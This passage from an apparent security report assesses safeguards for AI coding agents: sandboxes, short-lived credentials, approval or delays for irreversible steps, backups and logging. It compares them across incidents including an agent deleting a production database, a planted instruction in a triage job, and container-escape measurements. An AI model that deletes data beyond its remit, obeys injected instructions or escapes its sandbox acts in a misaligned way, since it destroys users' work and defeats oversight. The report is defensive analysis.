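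Sandboxing seems to cause only modest inconvenience. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own use of Codex, about 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Package installation is harder to sandbox because it normally requires network access. One solution is to download packages in a first phase with network access but no secrets, then run them in a second phase without network access. The cloud version of Codex comes close to this, but its secrets are available in the first phase.

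Agents can still destroy anything inside the sandbox, including the project they are working on. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Yan that takes snapshots of files so that a destructive command can be reversed. Snapshots would help with files on the same machine but not with the PocketOS database, which was on Railway's servers. They also cite a 2026 study by Marchand and colleagues that measures how often models escape from containers, so a container shouldn't be the only barrier around valuable data.

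Credentials determine what an agent, or a thief, can do outside the sandbox. OWASP recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. At PocketOS, a token that could change domain names but not delete volumes would have stopped the deletion, though Railway had no simple way to restrict a token like that. In the Cline case, the thief probably took the publishing token by early February and used it on 17 February. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. However, malicious code in the release job could still have published something while the token was valid.

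OWASP recommends storing secrets in environment variables or a secrets vault, not in project files, to keep them out of the text sent to the model's provider. A vault that supplies a temporary credential only to the step that needs it is safer than environment variables, because any program the agent starts can normally read the agent's environment variables. The torchtriton malware read its victims' environment variables in this way.

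Human approval makes the most sense for actions that can't be undone. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from four allied countries released joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security*, a secondary summary, the guidance calls for human approval of financial transactions, data deletion and infrastructure changes, and recommends keeping an inventory of agents and their credentials.

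A developer who had to approve all 350 packages in Bloom Security's high estimate would see about 16 prompts per working day. Automatic checks are better suited to that volume. Prompts about deleting a database would be rare enough to stand out. That should help, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. But they caught only about 17% even at the start, so rarity alone may not make people careful. Human and automatic reviewers can also both be deceived.

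Delaying a deletion is often a more reliable safeguard than a confirmation prompt. Railway's 48-hour recovery period, which now also covers deletions made through its API, lets customers undo a deletion after they notice the result. The main drawbacks are that deleted data keeps taking up storage and that permanent removal takes longer when a customer wants the data gone.

### Repairing the damage

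Backups limit a loss to whatever changed since the last copy, which for PocketOS initially meant three months of changes. A backup also has to survive the event that destroys the original. It doesn't protect against deletion by the agent if the agent's credentials can delete both copies, or if deleting the disk also deletes its backups. It's also worth restoring a backup occasionally to check that it works, as the experience of the producers of *The Challenge* shows.

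A developer who regularly uploads commits to a remote repository can recover the project even if an agent deletes the local Git folder, as long as the agent's credentials don't allow it to erase the remote history too. Databases, large data files and local settings need their own backups because they usually aren't stored in Git.

Asking an agent to review what it has just installed can reveal a problem early. In ten runs, Bagmar and Saraf let Sonnet install a package from an untrusted registry, then asked it for "a quick security review". It identified the package as suspicious every time and recommended removing it. The request itself prompted Sonnet to look for problems, and the package's code had already run by then. But the review took almost no effort, and a harness could request one automatically.

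Removing a malicious package isn't always enough, because malware such as Mini Shai-Hulud leaves commands in other files. Logs help teams find these commands, particularly if the agent can't alter the logs. The most useful logs record every command, package version and registry, along with the task that led to the installation. Recording failed installs is also useful, because they may reveal invented package names before an attacker registers them. OWASP also advises teams to record who approved each AI-generated change and which model produced it.

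CISA advises replacing every secret that compromised machines or build servers could reach, including cloud, registry and repository credentials. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* reports that CISA gave similar advice after an npm attack in 2025 and told companies to go back to package versions from before 16 September. This step failed at Cline, where the team deleted the wrong token and believed the problem was solved. A team can avoid that mistake by keeping a list of its tokens and testing that the old ones no longer work.

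### Four cases compared

The table gives estimates of what each safeguard would have done in four cases. They are judgements based on the known facts, because nobody has repeated the cases with the safeguards in place. The estimates for react-codeshift are for a scenario in which an attacker registered the name before Eriksen did.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | react-codeshift | Untrusted registry in a README | Cline |
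|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Uncertain | Uncertain | Usually helps, if it mentions registries | Unreliable against a planted instruction |
| Pre-install check | No effect | Helps if it covers `npx` and the name is new | Blocks the install | Might block the install in the triage job |
| Lockfile with hashes | No effect | No effect | Protects only packages already in it | Protects projects locked to an older release |
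| No install scripts | No effect | No effect; `npx` runs the package's program | No effect on code that runs at import | Stops the scripts in both the triage job and the release |
| Approved registries only | No effect | No effect; the package is on npm | Blocks the install | No effect |
| Seven-day cooldown | No effect | Helps only in the first week | Unreliable, because the attacker's registry supplies the dates | Protects users from the unauthorised release |
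| Sandbox | Prevents the deletion if it hides the token or blocks Railway | Limits theft | Limits theft, and can block the registry | Protects the release job if it shares no cache with triage |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Prevent the deletion | Limit what a thief can do | Limit what a thief can do | Prevent the later use of the stolen token |
| Approval or delay for irreversible steps | A delay allows recovery | No effect | No effect | Helps only if npm itself requires approval for a release |
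| Separate, recent backup | Restores the data | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Revoking tokens afterwards | Too late | Limits further misuse | Limits further misuse | Prevents the release if the team revokes the right token |
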